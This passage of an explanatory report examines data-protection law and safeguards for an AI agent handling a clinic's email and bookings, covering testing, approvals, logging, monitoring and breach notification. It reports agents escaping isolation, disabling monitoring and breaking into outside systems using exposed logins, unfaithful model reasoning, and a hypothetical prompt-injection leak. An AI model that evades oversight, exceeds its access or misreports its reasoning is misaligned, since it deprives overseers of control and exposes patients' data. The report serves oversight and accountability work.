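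The PDPC's main criticism was that the company had not tested the code well enough. The employee had checked the activity logs but never looked at the test email. The logs would have shown that messages were going out, but not that recipients could see each other's addresses. Even opening a test email might not have helped if the employee had sent it to only one address, because no other address would have appeared. A test with two dummy accounts would have exposed the mistake in minutes, so the company could hardly have argued that the precaution was too burdensome.

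The commission also found that the company had relied on one employee, with no supervisor to review the work and no policy on using AI tools. It had made similar criticisms of other companies in cases that didn't involve AI. PDPC's *Undertaking by Jade E-Services Singapore Pte Ltd* concerns a marketing email wrongly sent to 456,868 people in 2021. The commission found that Jade had no sufficiently robust process for catching employees' errors. PDPC's *Voluntary Undertaking by Asia Properties & Assets Consultancy Pte Ltd*, from February 2026, states that organisations "cannot merely rely on the diligence of individual employees".

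On 2 September the PDPC accepted Bee Cheng Hiang's voluntary undertaking, a formal promise to improve its compliance. Chee notes that the commission found no evidence of further misuse of the addresses. The company had already stopped the mailing, told its customers and begun having two employees check every bulk email. It promised tests with dummy accounts, an independent technical review of AI-written code that involves personal data, and software that blocks a mass mailing with several addresses in one field. The block is probably the most valuable of these because it works even when nobody notices the mistake.

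An undertaking can also cover advance assessments. The car dealer in PDPC's *Voluntary Undertaking by Cycle & Carriage Industries Pte Ltd* promised security reviews of source code and an impact assessment for the software modules that process personal data. The commission said it would verify compliance and could issue a direction if the company broke its promises.

### How many tests are enough

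Bee Cheng Hiang's program would have made the same mistake every time, so one good test would have found it. An agent is less consistent, so a single test proves little. If it fails on a proportion p of emails, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the clinic tries 100 typical emails from invented patients and finds no mistakes. An agent that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test. If the clinic sends 10,000 replies a year, that agent would get about 300 wrong. To rule out a failure rate of 0.1% or higher with 95% confidence, the clinic would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

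A clinic with six staff will not write 3,000 test emails, but its supplier could generate them and share the results. The clinic could then focus on hard cases from its own work, running each one many times. These should include two patients named Pryce, a message containing planted instructions, and a request to copy in a relative.

### When human approval counts

Human approval is most useful for actions that are hard to undo. If the agent moves Pryce's appointment to the wrong free slot, a receptionist can move it back in the morning, but nobody can recall an email. The clinic might require approval for replies containing health details, messages to unregistered addresses, changes to a patient's contact details and cancellations the patient did not request. Staff should also approve any change to the agent's permissions.

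The approval screen should show the reviewer the patient's email, the full reply, the address it will be sent to, any attachments and the date of birth on the record the agent used. A prompt such as "Reply to Pryce about appointment: approve?" is not enough. Ordinary software should fetch these details directly, because an agent that has confused the two Pryces will also confuse them in its summary. The reviewer also needs enough time to read the reply and the authority to reject it.

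Even experts tend to accept a computer's suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

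Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users approved by habit. But people who rarely find anything wrong have little reason to keep looking closely.

The clinic's earlier calculation assumed that a reviewer would cut the yearly chance of a full leak from 2% to 0.5%. If careless reviewers prevented only half as many leaks, the chance would fall only to 1.25%. Approval would then cost €60,000 but avoid only €45,000 of expected harm. The clinic can check how attentive its reviewers are by occasionally putting a deliberate mistake in the queue, with software that blocks the message if someone approves it.

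### Article 22 and automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A controller may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the decision uses health data, the controller needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

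Deciding that Pryce's dizziness can wait three weeks would probably affect her significantly, because it delays her access to care, while moving her appointment from morning to afternoon probably would not. If the agent ranks patients by urgency, the clinic should have someone with medical training make the decision.

A token human approval does not exempt a decision from Article 22. Under EU regulators' guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision if a lender drew strongly on it. A patient could make the same argument about an agent's urgency rating if staff almost never changed the agent's ratings. In the UK, a 2025 statute replaced Article 22 with looser rules, but it kept tighter restrictions on decisions that use health data, and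 its test is whether human involvement was "meaningful".

Sending a medication list to the wrong patient is a security failure rather than a decision covered by Article 22. That article therefore does not require the clinic to approve every email, though Article 32 might require it to approve some.

### Monitoring and stopping an agent

A live monitor is software that checks what an agent is doing and raises an alert or stops it. It can also reduce how many messages people have to approve. Suppose ten of the clinic's 10,000 yearly replies would go to the wrong person. A monitor that catches 90% of misdirected replies and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones would hold back nine of the ten and miss one. It would also hold back about 100 correct replies. The receptionist would check about two replies a week, and roughly one in twelve of those would be misdirected.

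Some developers build monitors into their products. OpenAI describes a monitor for long-running tasks that can pause a session and ask the user to look more closely. When the company replayed a small set of internal cases in which its model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before. The company judged all the missed actions to be low severity.

An alert achieves little if nobody acts on it quickly. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent training on search tasks got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The agent still ran for two and a half hours, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*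 (2026), so most of that time passed after the person had started checking.

OpenAI has since described a much faster way to stop its models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers the company's safeguards from training to public release, including a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that output also stops if the central system fails. The infrastructure that runs the model carries out the halt, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function. 日本時事新聞 attributes the remaining delay to stored permission checks and says OpenAI is working to eliminate it.

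The 35 seconds exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. If an agent sent an email every two seconds, it would send about 17 while the system shut it down, but 4,500 in two and a half hours. An automatic circuit breaker would avoid most of that delay in clear cases, such as a sudden burst of messages.

OpenAI built its system for research on its own computers, so the clinic does not get it by renting a model. But the clinic could achieve much the same by cancelling the agent's login to the mailbox and booking system. Any member of staff should be able to do this without phoning the supplier, and the agent should be unable to reverse it or switch off the monitor. The clinic should also rehearse stopping the agent partway through a task, because if it has cancelled Pryce's old appointment but not yet booked the new one, someone has to find out before Thursday.

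### Teams of agents

Some products divide a job among several agents. At the clinic, one might read the email, another change the booking and a third write the reply. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents usually did worse on safety than a single agent using the same model.

In one experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of one manager and eight programmers built the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7,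 but five or less for two less capable models.

More capable models did not always make worse teams. On the task of building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A clinic therefore cannot predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of one agent, or from a team's results on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tended to finish their own part without running the whole program on real data. When they saw that it would harm patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, the average gap on the sepsis task was 24 points. It shrank to four once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.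 These behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

The researchers tried several obvious remedies that proved unreliable: having agents review one another's work, assigning dedicated reviewers, telling reviewers to look for safety problems and setting up a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with authority to change any part of the system. Appointing that agent without written requirements worked less consistently, and written requirements alone helped only modestly. Even with both, an eight-point gap remained for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

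All the models came from Anthropic, and none of the tasks involved sending messages to real people, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a team would confuse two patients. But the same kind of failure could happen at the clinic if the booking agent picked the wrong Pryce and the writing agent treated that choice as already checked. The clinic could put one agent in charge of checking the final reply, but giving it the study's broad authority would conflict with least privilege. It would be safer to let that agent block any reply but see only the name, date of birth and registered address it needs for the check.

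Human checkers can also rely on each other. Bee Cheng Hiang now has two employees verify each bulk email, and either might assume that the other has opened the test message. The company could avoid this at no cost by assigning one of them to open it.

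## Logs and audits

A clinic needs logs because it may have to prove, years later, which limits applied to its agent and what the agent did on a particular night. The GDPR puts the burden of proving safeguards on the clinic, and a manager's memory of the settings is poor evidence.

The European Court of Human Rights considered the effect of missing logs in *I v Finland* (2008). A nurse with HIV was a patient at the public hospital where she worked, and she suspected that colleagues had read her records. The hospital's system kept only the five most recent viewings of a file, listed by department, and deleted those when the file went back to the archive. She sued in Finland and lost because she could not prove that anyone had looked without permission. The European Court held that Finland had violated her right to respect for private life. It reasoned that she would have been in a better position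 if the hospital had restricted access or logged everyone who opened her file, so her lack of proof should not have counted against her.

English courts may reach a similar result in negligence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a claim over a seaman's hearing loss, the employer had breached its duty to measure the noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty deprives the claimant of evidence risks adverse findings of fact. A patient could use that reasoning against a clinic that kept no logs, if she first showed that it had a duty to keep them.

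### What to record

The GDPR does not specify what a log should contain. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends keeping at least the prompts, the outputs, the tool calls, the searches of stored material, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. The clinic should also record approvals and versions. Each entry needs a time and a task number, and between them the entries for a task should cover:

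- Instruction: the email or staff request that started the task, and the version of the clinic's standing instructions
- Identity and permissions: which agent acted, for whom, through which account, and what that account could do at the time
- Data accessed: every record, older email and memory note that the software gave the model
- Tool call: the tool, the exact values the agent entered, and the tool's response
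- Output: the message as sent, with all recipients and attachments
- Approval: who approved the step and what they saw on the screen, or the rule that let it through without approval
- Model version: the exact model and its settings

The log should record the agent's permissions because they change. If the clinic checks the agent's account in September, it will see what the agent can open then, which may differ from what it could open in June.

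A small organisation could easily get the identity field wrong by letting the agent use a person's login. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warned the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that this makes the agent's actions indistinguishable from the person's in every audit log. The clinic might then blame its practice manager for an email the agent sent.

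Ordinary software should write the log, because a language model may report a step it never took. The agent should not be able to edit the log, since OpenAI's internal agents have disabled monitoring. When several agents share a job, each handover needs its own entry, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) recommends.

### Tracing one email to the wrong patient

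Suppose Joan Pryce emails the clinic one evening in June to move another appointment. She gets no reply, and the next day the colleague who shares her surname has her medication list. The agent's log for that task might look like this:

| Time | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 21:14:02 | Instruction | Email from Joan Pryce's registered address: please move Thursday's appointment to the afternoon |
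| 21:14:03 | Identity and permissions | Account "booking-agent", acting for the clinic; can read bookings and medication lists, change bookings, send email with attachments |
| 21:14:03 | Model version | Version 4.2, standard settings |
| 21:14:05 | Data accessed | Search for "Pryce": patients 20417 and 31882 |
| 21:14:07 | Data accessed | Booking and medication list of patient 20417 |
| 21:14:08 | Data accessed | Memory note 556, saved 3 March: "Pryce has a new email address, r.pryce81@…" |
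| 21:14:15 | Tool call | Booking system: move patient 20417 to Thursday 15:30. Response: done |
| 21:14:20 | Approval | None; rule 4 lets booking confirmations through |
| 21:14:21 | Tool call | Email system: send to r.pryce81@…, attach medication list of patient 20417. Response: sent |
| 21:14:21 | Output | Full text of the confirmation, with the attachment |

An investigator would start with the email and work backwards. It went to an address that Joan had not written from. The agent had identified the right patient, since it opened Joan's record (20417) and moved her appointment. The address is not in her record, but it is in memory note 556. The log for 3 March shows that the agent saved this note while answering the other Pryce, patient 31882, who had changed her email address. The note contained a surname but no patient number, so in June the software retrieved it for the wrong person.

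The other entries show two weaknesses. The account could open medication lists and attach files, and rule 4 let confirmations through even with an attachment. The clinic can fix both, file its notes by patient number, and search the log for other messages that relied on a note that gave only a surname.

Without the entry for note 556, the inquiry would probably fail. That entry could easily be missing, because a log that covers the clinic's databases may leave out the agent's own memory. The investigator would see the correct search, record and appointment, but no apparent source for the address. The clinic might conclude that the model had invented the address and switch to another model. The note would still be in the agent's memory, and Joan's next confirmation could go to the same colleague.

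### Whether to believe the agent's explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the clinic could save that reasoning too. Suppose the June log also contained the sentence "Sending the confirmation to the address on the patient's file." This would be false, because the address came from the note, and an investigator who believed it would look in the wrong place.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this kind of reliability in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Newer models may do better, but some suppliers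 show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which is further removed from whatever produced the action.

Questioning the agent afterwards is even less reliable. The model retains no memory of the task, so it can only generate a plausible account from whatever the clinic provides.

The written reasoning can still provide leads. If it mentioned a "new address", the investigator could look for the source of that idea. But a better test is to rerun the task in a copy of the system with the same model version and data, and change one thing. If the email went to the wrong address in 37 of 50 runs with note 556 and in none of 50 without it, the note was almost certainly the cause, whatever the model wrote. For this test, the clinic would need the full prompt, the model version and a supplier that still offered that version.

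Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection* reports the AEPD's view that an agent's "reasoning chain" can show where personal data came from and how the agent used it, if the organisation designs its logging to capture this. This is consistent with the research because "reasoning chain" here includes tool calls and stored information, which software can record without relying on the model's explanation.

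### The EU AI Act's logging rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has three articles on logs, all limited to systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the systems in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other systems, it does not specify whether a log must include memory notes like number 556.

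Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider (broadly, the developer) to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, sets the matching rule for deployers. Both articles allow other laws, particularly data protection law, to change the period.

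None of these logging duties applied as of December 2026. An amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex in July, delayed the logging rules without changing them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law, such as many medical devices. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards on how providers can comply.

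The clinic's booking agent probably falls outside both categories. An agent that sorted emergency patients by urgency would be high-risk because Annex III covers emergency triage. One that ranked patients for routine appointments would be harder to classify and might count as a medical device. The amendment excludes systems used only for convenience or efficiency from the definition of a safety component, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification at about the same time, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

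If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use on the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private clinic that bought a triage agent in November 2027 could therefore argue that it had no duty under the Act to keep logs. That argument might fail after the supplier's next major model update, if the update counted as a significant design change.

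The retention duties also cover only logs that an organisation controls. If the clinic rents its agent, the supplier may hold the prompts and memory notes, and could delete them after six months, while the clinic has only its booking and email records. The contract should give the clinic the right to obtain a full copy of the logs and to order the supplier to preserve particular entries.

### Logs as a second set of patient records

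The clinic's log would hold patients' emails and the agent's replies, so it might be a more convenient target for a thief than the patient records. It could also contain working logins. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, notes that people often leave access keys unprotected in logs. The Cloud Security Alliance accepts that logging conflicts with privacy, but advises organisations to keep their logs and protect them as archives of sensitive data.

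Patients can also ask to see what the logs contain about them. According to Linklaters, the AEPD considers that prompts can be personal data and so fall within an access request. In C-579/21, *Pankki S* (2023), a customer of a Finnish bank, who also worked there, asked which colleagues had looked at his data. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the viewings, but not generally to the employees' names unless he needed them to exercise his rights. Even then, the employees' own rights would have to be weighed.

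An agent has no privacy of its own, so the clinic would have little reason to hide from Joan that its agent had opened her record. The clinic would have to remove the other Pryce's email address before giving her a copy of the June log. The GDPR normally allows one month for a reply, which is ample only if the clinic can search its log by patient number.

The clinic can reduce the danger in several ways, each of which may cost it some evidence.

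Redacting names, addresses and diagnoses before the software saves an entry reduces the harm from a leak. But if the software had replaced every address with the word "email", nobody in the June inquiry could have seen that the agent used the wrong one. The software could instead replace each address with its own code and store the key elsewhere, so that reviewers could still tell addresses apart. The coded log would remain personal data while the clinic held the key, and filters would miss some details in free text.

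With separate storage, the clinic keeps the bare events in one log and the full text in a locked store that perhaps only two people can open. Staff can then investigate most faults without reading patients' emails, but they may be delayed for hours if neither of those two people is available on a Sunday. The store also has to keep the medication list exactly as the agent sent it, because a link to the current list would show something different after the next prescription. The AEPD goes further and suggests "no log" zones where appropriate. The clinic might use one for messages about domestic violence, but if the agent mishandled such a message, the clinic would have no record of one of its most harmful mistakes.

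Limited retention is the hardest to get right. Joan might not hear about the June leak until January, and if the clinic deleted the full text after six months, it would be gone by then. In England she would generally have six years to sue in negligence, or three for personal injury, but the clinic could hardly justify keeping every patient's emails for six years in case one patient sued. It could keep the full text for six months and the coded events for longer. When someone complains, it should immediately exempt the relevant entries from deletion. The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply to data that an organisation needs to defend a legal claim. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen calls the AI Act's six-month period for high-risk systems a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, but a clinic still needs a reason to keep logs for longer.

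Tamper-evident records show whether anyone has changed the log. The software gives each entry a short fingerprint, which it calculates from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ is its fingerprint and H is the function that calculates it. If someone alters the fifth entry, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the clinic should send the latest one to an outsider every night. The method cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded.

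The chain also conflicts with deletion, because erasing an old email breaks it just as forging one does. The software can avoid this by storing the email elsewhere and putting only its fingerprint in the chain. It should mix a secret random number into the fingerprint and destroy that number along with the email. Otherwise, someone could guess what the email said and check the guess against the fingerprint. A practice with six staff will not build any of this, but it could copy its log every night to an account that neither the agent nor the practice manager can edit.

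### What an outside auditor can verify

An auditor can test the agent's permissions directly by logging in as the agent and trying to open the doctors' notes. California's rules require audit findings to rest on this kind of specific evidence. The auditor can also check whether the log is complete by comparing it with records that the agent's software does not control. If the email server shows that the agent sent 10,012 messages and the log shows 10,000, the log is missing twelve messages.

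Reading a sample of replies is less useful when mistakes are rare. If ten of the clinic's 10,000 yearly replies went to the wrong person, an auditor who read 300 at random would have about a 26% chance of finding at least one of them. But software could compare every recipient with the registered address of the patient whose record the agent had opened. That would flag the June email, along with some harmless ones, such as a copy sent to a relative at the patient's request. This works only if the log records both the recipient and the data accessed.

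An audit cannot establish that the agent will behave well next month, particularly if the supplier replaces the model. The clinic's auditor also cannot normally confirm that the supplier deletes prompts when it says it does, because the prompts are on the supplier's servers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send a system inputs and read its outputs will miss problems they could find by examining its internal workings and documentation. A regulator or a court decides whether the safeguards were legally appropriate, though a recent independent review is useful evidence.

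EU regulators will have stronger powers than a private auditor. Under the amended AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can order the companies it supervises to keep data and explain their systems, and can appoint independent auditors to help. It directly supervises mainly systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, so it is more likely to investigate the clinic's supplier than the clinic. The amendment also includes agentic AI in a technology list that independent assessment bodies must use to specify which systems they want to assess.

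### Standards for identifying agents

To be reliable, a log must accurately record which agent acted and for whom. By mid-2026 no single standard for agent identity had won formal approval, according to the trade publication Forkast. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST published in February, proposes applying existing login standards to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues ask how agents can log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to link each action to a person's authorisation. They also propose tracking where prompts and input data came from, which at the clinic could include the origin of note 556.

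OAuth, one of the standards under consideration, lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without that person's password. The program presents a digital token instead, and an extension to OAuth lets the token identify both the person and the program acting for them. If a receptionist asked the clinic's agent to move a booking, the booking system could record the receptionist and the agent separately. If the agent acted at night with no staff involved, the token would identify only the agent.

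NIST said in its August post that existing standards can handle many agents used within organisations. Consumers' agents are harder to handle, because a business has little control over them and may not be able to tell them from people. If Joan's personal assistant logged in to the clinic's website with her password, the clinic's log would show only that Joan had logged in. NIST's project will not initially cover outside agents from untrusted sources.

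*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST now plans a demonstration project, and the NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, still invites comments on its page *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The law firm Pillsbury points out that NIST's work in this area is not binding but that its frameworks often influence supervisors and buyers. A patient's lawyer could eventually cite a finished guide as evidence of good practice, but the draft is much less useful for that purpose because it is full of questions.

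At its November meeting in San Francisco, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed how to trace agents' actions. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants also considered the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. The clinic would need to identify the software to learn which product had failed, and the running copy to learn which task had gone wrong.

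Flanagan worries most that better identification of agents could expose the people who use them. If Joan's assistant gave the same identifier to her clinic, a pharmacy and a recruitment site, someone who combined the three logs could learn that she was ill and looking for a new job. Flanagan notes that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. That would work for a question about opening hours, but the clinic needs to know that an appointment is Joan's before it can move it.

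## Notification and compensation after personal data leaks

The clinic can see from the June log that its agent emailed Joan Pryce's medication list to the colleague who shares her surname. It now has a few days to decide whether to report the mistake, and to whom. If Joan wants compensation, she has to link her harm to something the clinic neglected to do, and the law has to recognise that kind of harm.

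### Which mistakes the clinic must report

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to accidental or unauthorised loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or access to it. The misdirected list is a breach, and so is an agent overwriting Joan's allergies with the other Pryce's, even if nobody outside the clinic sees either record. If the agent reads ten years of notes it had permission to open, however, the clinic has no security failure to report, although it is probably breaking the data minimisation rule.

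A controller must report a breach to the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected without undue delay. It must keep a record of every breach, including those it decides not to report.

If the agent had sent Joan's new appointment time to the wrong patient, and that patient had deleted the email unread, an entry in that record would probably be enough. If it had sent her list to a hospital pharmacist who confirmed deleting it, EU regulators' guidelines would let the clinic count the recipient's trustworthiness in its favour. But Joan's colleague has read the list and talked about it, so the clinic should tell both the regulator and Joan. It has to tell her what happened, what the consequences may be and what it is doing about them. It should be careful about naming the recipient, because doing so would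 reveal that the colleague is also a patient.

### When the 72 hours start

The controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible. It may become aware long after the leak happened. Under the regulators' guidelines, a controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data.

Suppose Joan phones at nine on a Friday morning to say that her colleague knows what tablets she takes. The colleague might have seen the packet on her desk, so the clinic can take a short time to check. If a receptionist opens the log at eleven and finds the attachment, the clinic has until eleven on Monday to report the leak, because weekends count. It can send an incomplete report and add the rest later. If the practice manager left Joan's complaint until Wednesday, a regulator would probably not accept that the clinic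 became aware only then, because under the guidelines it should have investigated promptly.

Joan might also complain by email, which the agent would read first. It could reply with an apology and an offer of another appointment, and no human might see the complaint for a week. Whether a clinic is "aware" of something that only its agent has processed is unsettled, but the clinic would struggle to argue that it was unaware, because it chose to have the agent read its email. It should have privacy complaints forwarded to a person automatically.

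The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the deadline to 96 hours and limit reports to high-risk breaches, which would still include Joan's case. HIPAA gives American medical practices up to 60 days to tell patients about a breach, counted from when they would have discovered it with reasonable diligence, so a practice does not get more time by failing to look. Australian organisations have 30 days to assess a suspected breach, and Australian Clinical Labs paid separate penalties for assessing its breach badly and reporting it late.

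### When the developer knows first

In October 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, reported in its *Advisories* that several AI developers had disclosed breaches of Indian organisations' live systems by their models during research and testing. The models read business records, including personal data, using logins exposed in configuration files, public code and loosely restricted cloud accounts. In some cases, agents found and used the same exposed login in separate operations. The organisations had not noticed the breaches and learned of them only because the developers reviewed their own records and volunteered the information.

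CERT-In did not name the developers or the organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's observation that governments now depend on the companies that cause such breaches to disclose them.

A case in Australia suggests how slow notification can be. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email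 almost 36 hours later.

*AI data breach exposes gaps in Australia's government cyber defences* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that the agent obtained non-public aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. If it accessed none, the incident was a serious intrusion but not a personal data breach, and the usual duty to notify would not have applied even if the agency had known about the intrusion immediately.

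Who has to notify depends on the developer's role. A company that hosts the clinic's agent is the clinic's processor and must tell the clinic about any breach without undue delay, however small the risk. The clinic then has 72 hours to report to the regulator, normally counted from when the processor tells it. "Undue delay" is open to interpretation, so the clinic's contract should set a limit, such as 24 hours.

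When a developer's experimental agent accidentally gets into a clinic's records, the developer is not the clinic's processor, and the GDPR's breach rules do not clearly require it to tell the clinic. This leaves the clinic with a duty to report a breach that only the developer knows about. If the agent kept copies of the records, the developer might be a controller for those copies and have to inform the patients, though it could argue that tracing them would take disproportionate effort. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, not to the clinic.

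OpenAI said in September that it and other AI companies lacked a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Australia's review of the Medicare incident recommended that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The government accepted the recommendation, but this created no new duty and set no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

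After a developer sends a warning, the recipient may have very little time to report the incident. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* notes that India's CERT-In can issue binding directions on incident reporting. CERT-In's 2022 directions give Indian organisations six hours to report after they notice an incident or are told of one. If the same deadline had applied to Services Australia and had run from the email's arrival, it would have passed before anyone opened the email.

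### Linking the harm to a missing safeguard

In a negligence claim, Joan must identify a precaution that the clinic neglected and that would probably have prevented her harm. Listing everything wrong with the clinic's security is not enough. Short-lived logins would not have stopped the June email, because the agent was using its own valid account. Checking the recipient's address against Joan's record would have stopped it.

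A compensation claim is harder to prove when the missing safeguard would have worked only some of the time. Suppose a malicious email tricks the agent into sending out every patient's record, and the clinic did not require human approval before the agent sent data. On the clinic's earlier figures, approval would have cut the yearly chance of such a leak from 2% to 0.5%, preventing three leaks in four, so a patient could argue that it would probably have prevented this one. With careless reviewers, the chance would have fallen only to 1.25%, preventing three leaks in eight. On those figures alone her claim would fail, because English courts generally require proof that a precaution would more likely than not have worked, and do not award three-eighths of the damages. She would do better to argue that the agent should never have had access to every record, since that limit would have prevented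 this leak whatever the email said.

The clinic may argue that the attacker caused the harm. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house left the front door unlocked while he went out for two hours to fetch wallpaper, and a thief stole jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because theft was the very risk that locking the door was meant to prevent. The same reasoning should apply to a clinic that gave its agent no protection against planted instructions, provided the clinic owed a duty to guard against them.

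When an agent leaks data through an unexpected step, it can be hard to prove that a safeguard would have prevented the leak. If the clinic had blocked attachments in June, the agent might have pasted Joan's medication list into the body of the email. Joan would have to show that the block would have prevented the disclosure, not just changed its form. Rerunning the task with the block in place could help, if the clinic's logs are good enough. Again, it would be easier for her to rely on the clinic's failure to limit the agent's access.

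CERT-In's finding that the weaknesses in India were conventional also helps claimants. They don't need to explain why a model searched for a login if the organisation had published that login in its code. It may be harder to show that the access caused them harm. A patient who suffers identity fraud in August will struggle to link it to a June leak if three other companies also lost her details that year.

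Under the GDPR, a clinic that neglected its security has to prove that the neglect did not cause the damage. Joan must still prove that she suffered damage and that the infringement caused it.

### What counts as harm

American federal courts have been the most demanding of people seeking compensation. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting company had wrongly flagged people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. Sergio Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people after a car dealer refused to sell to him because of such an alert. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only the 1,853 whose misleading reports had gone to third parties could claim damages over them in federal court. The false alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files, which the majority compared to an insulting letter that is never sent.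 It held that a risk of future harm was not enough by itself to claim damages.

Joan could probably satisfy that test, since the clinic's agent disclosed private medical facts and people learned them. Patients whose records the agent had mixed up only inside the clinic's system probably could not. The ruling rests on constitutional limits on federal courts, so state courts may still hear such claims.

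EU law starts from a similar principle but sets a lower threshold for claimants. In C-300/21, *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Austrian postal service had used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies. One man sought €1,000 because he was upset at being linked to a party he did not support, although nobody outside the postal service had received the information. The Court of Justice held that claimants must prove that a breach of the GDPR caused them damage, but that the damage need not reach any level of seriousness. A national court therefore cannot dismiss real distress as too minor.

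Seven months later, in C-340/21, the court accepted that fear of future misuse can count as damage if the fear is well founded in the circumstances. But in the case of the appliance buyer whose paperwork went to another customer, it held that a purely hypothetical risk was not enough where nobody had read the documents. People whose records an AI model read during a test might face the same objection if the developer could show that it had deleted the data and that no person had seen it.

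The closest EU case to Joan's is C-655/23, *Quirin Privatbank* (2025). A bank employee sent a message about a job applicant's pay negotiations to the wrong person, who had once worked with the applicant. The court held that claimants can be compensated for negative feelings such as fear or annoyance if they prove that they have those feelings and that the infringement caused them. Joan's embarrassment at work would very likely qualify.

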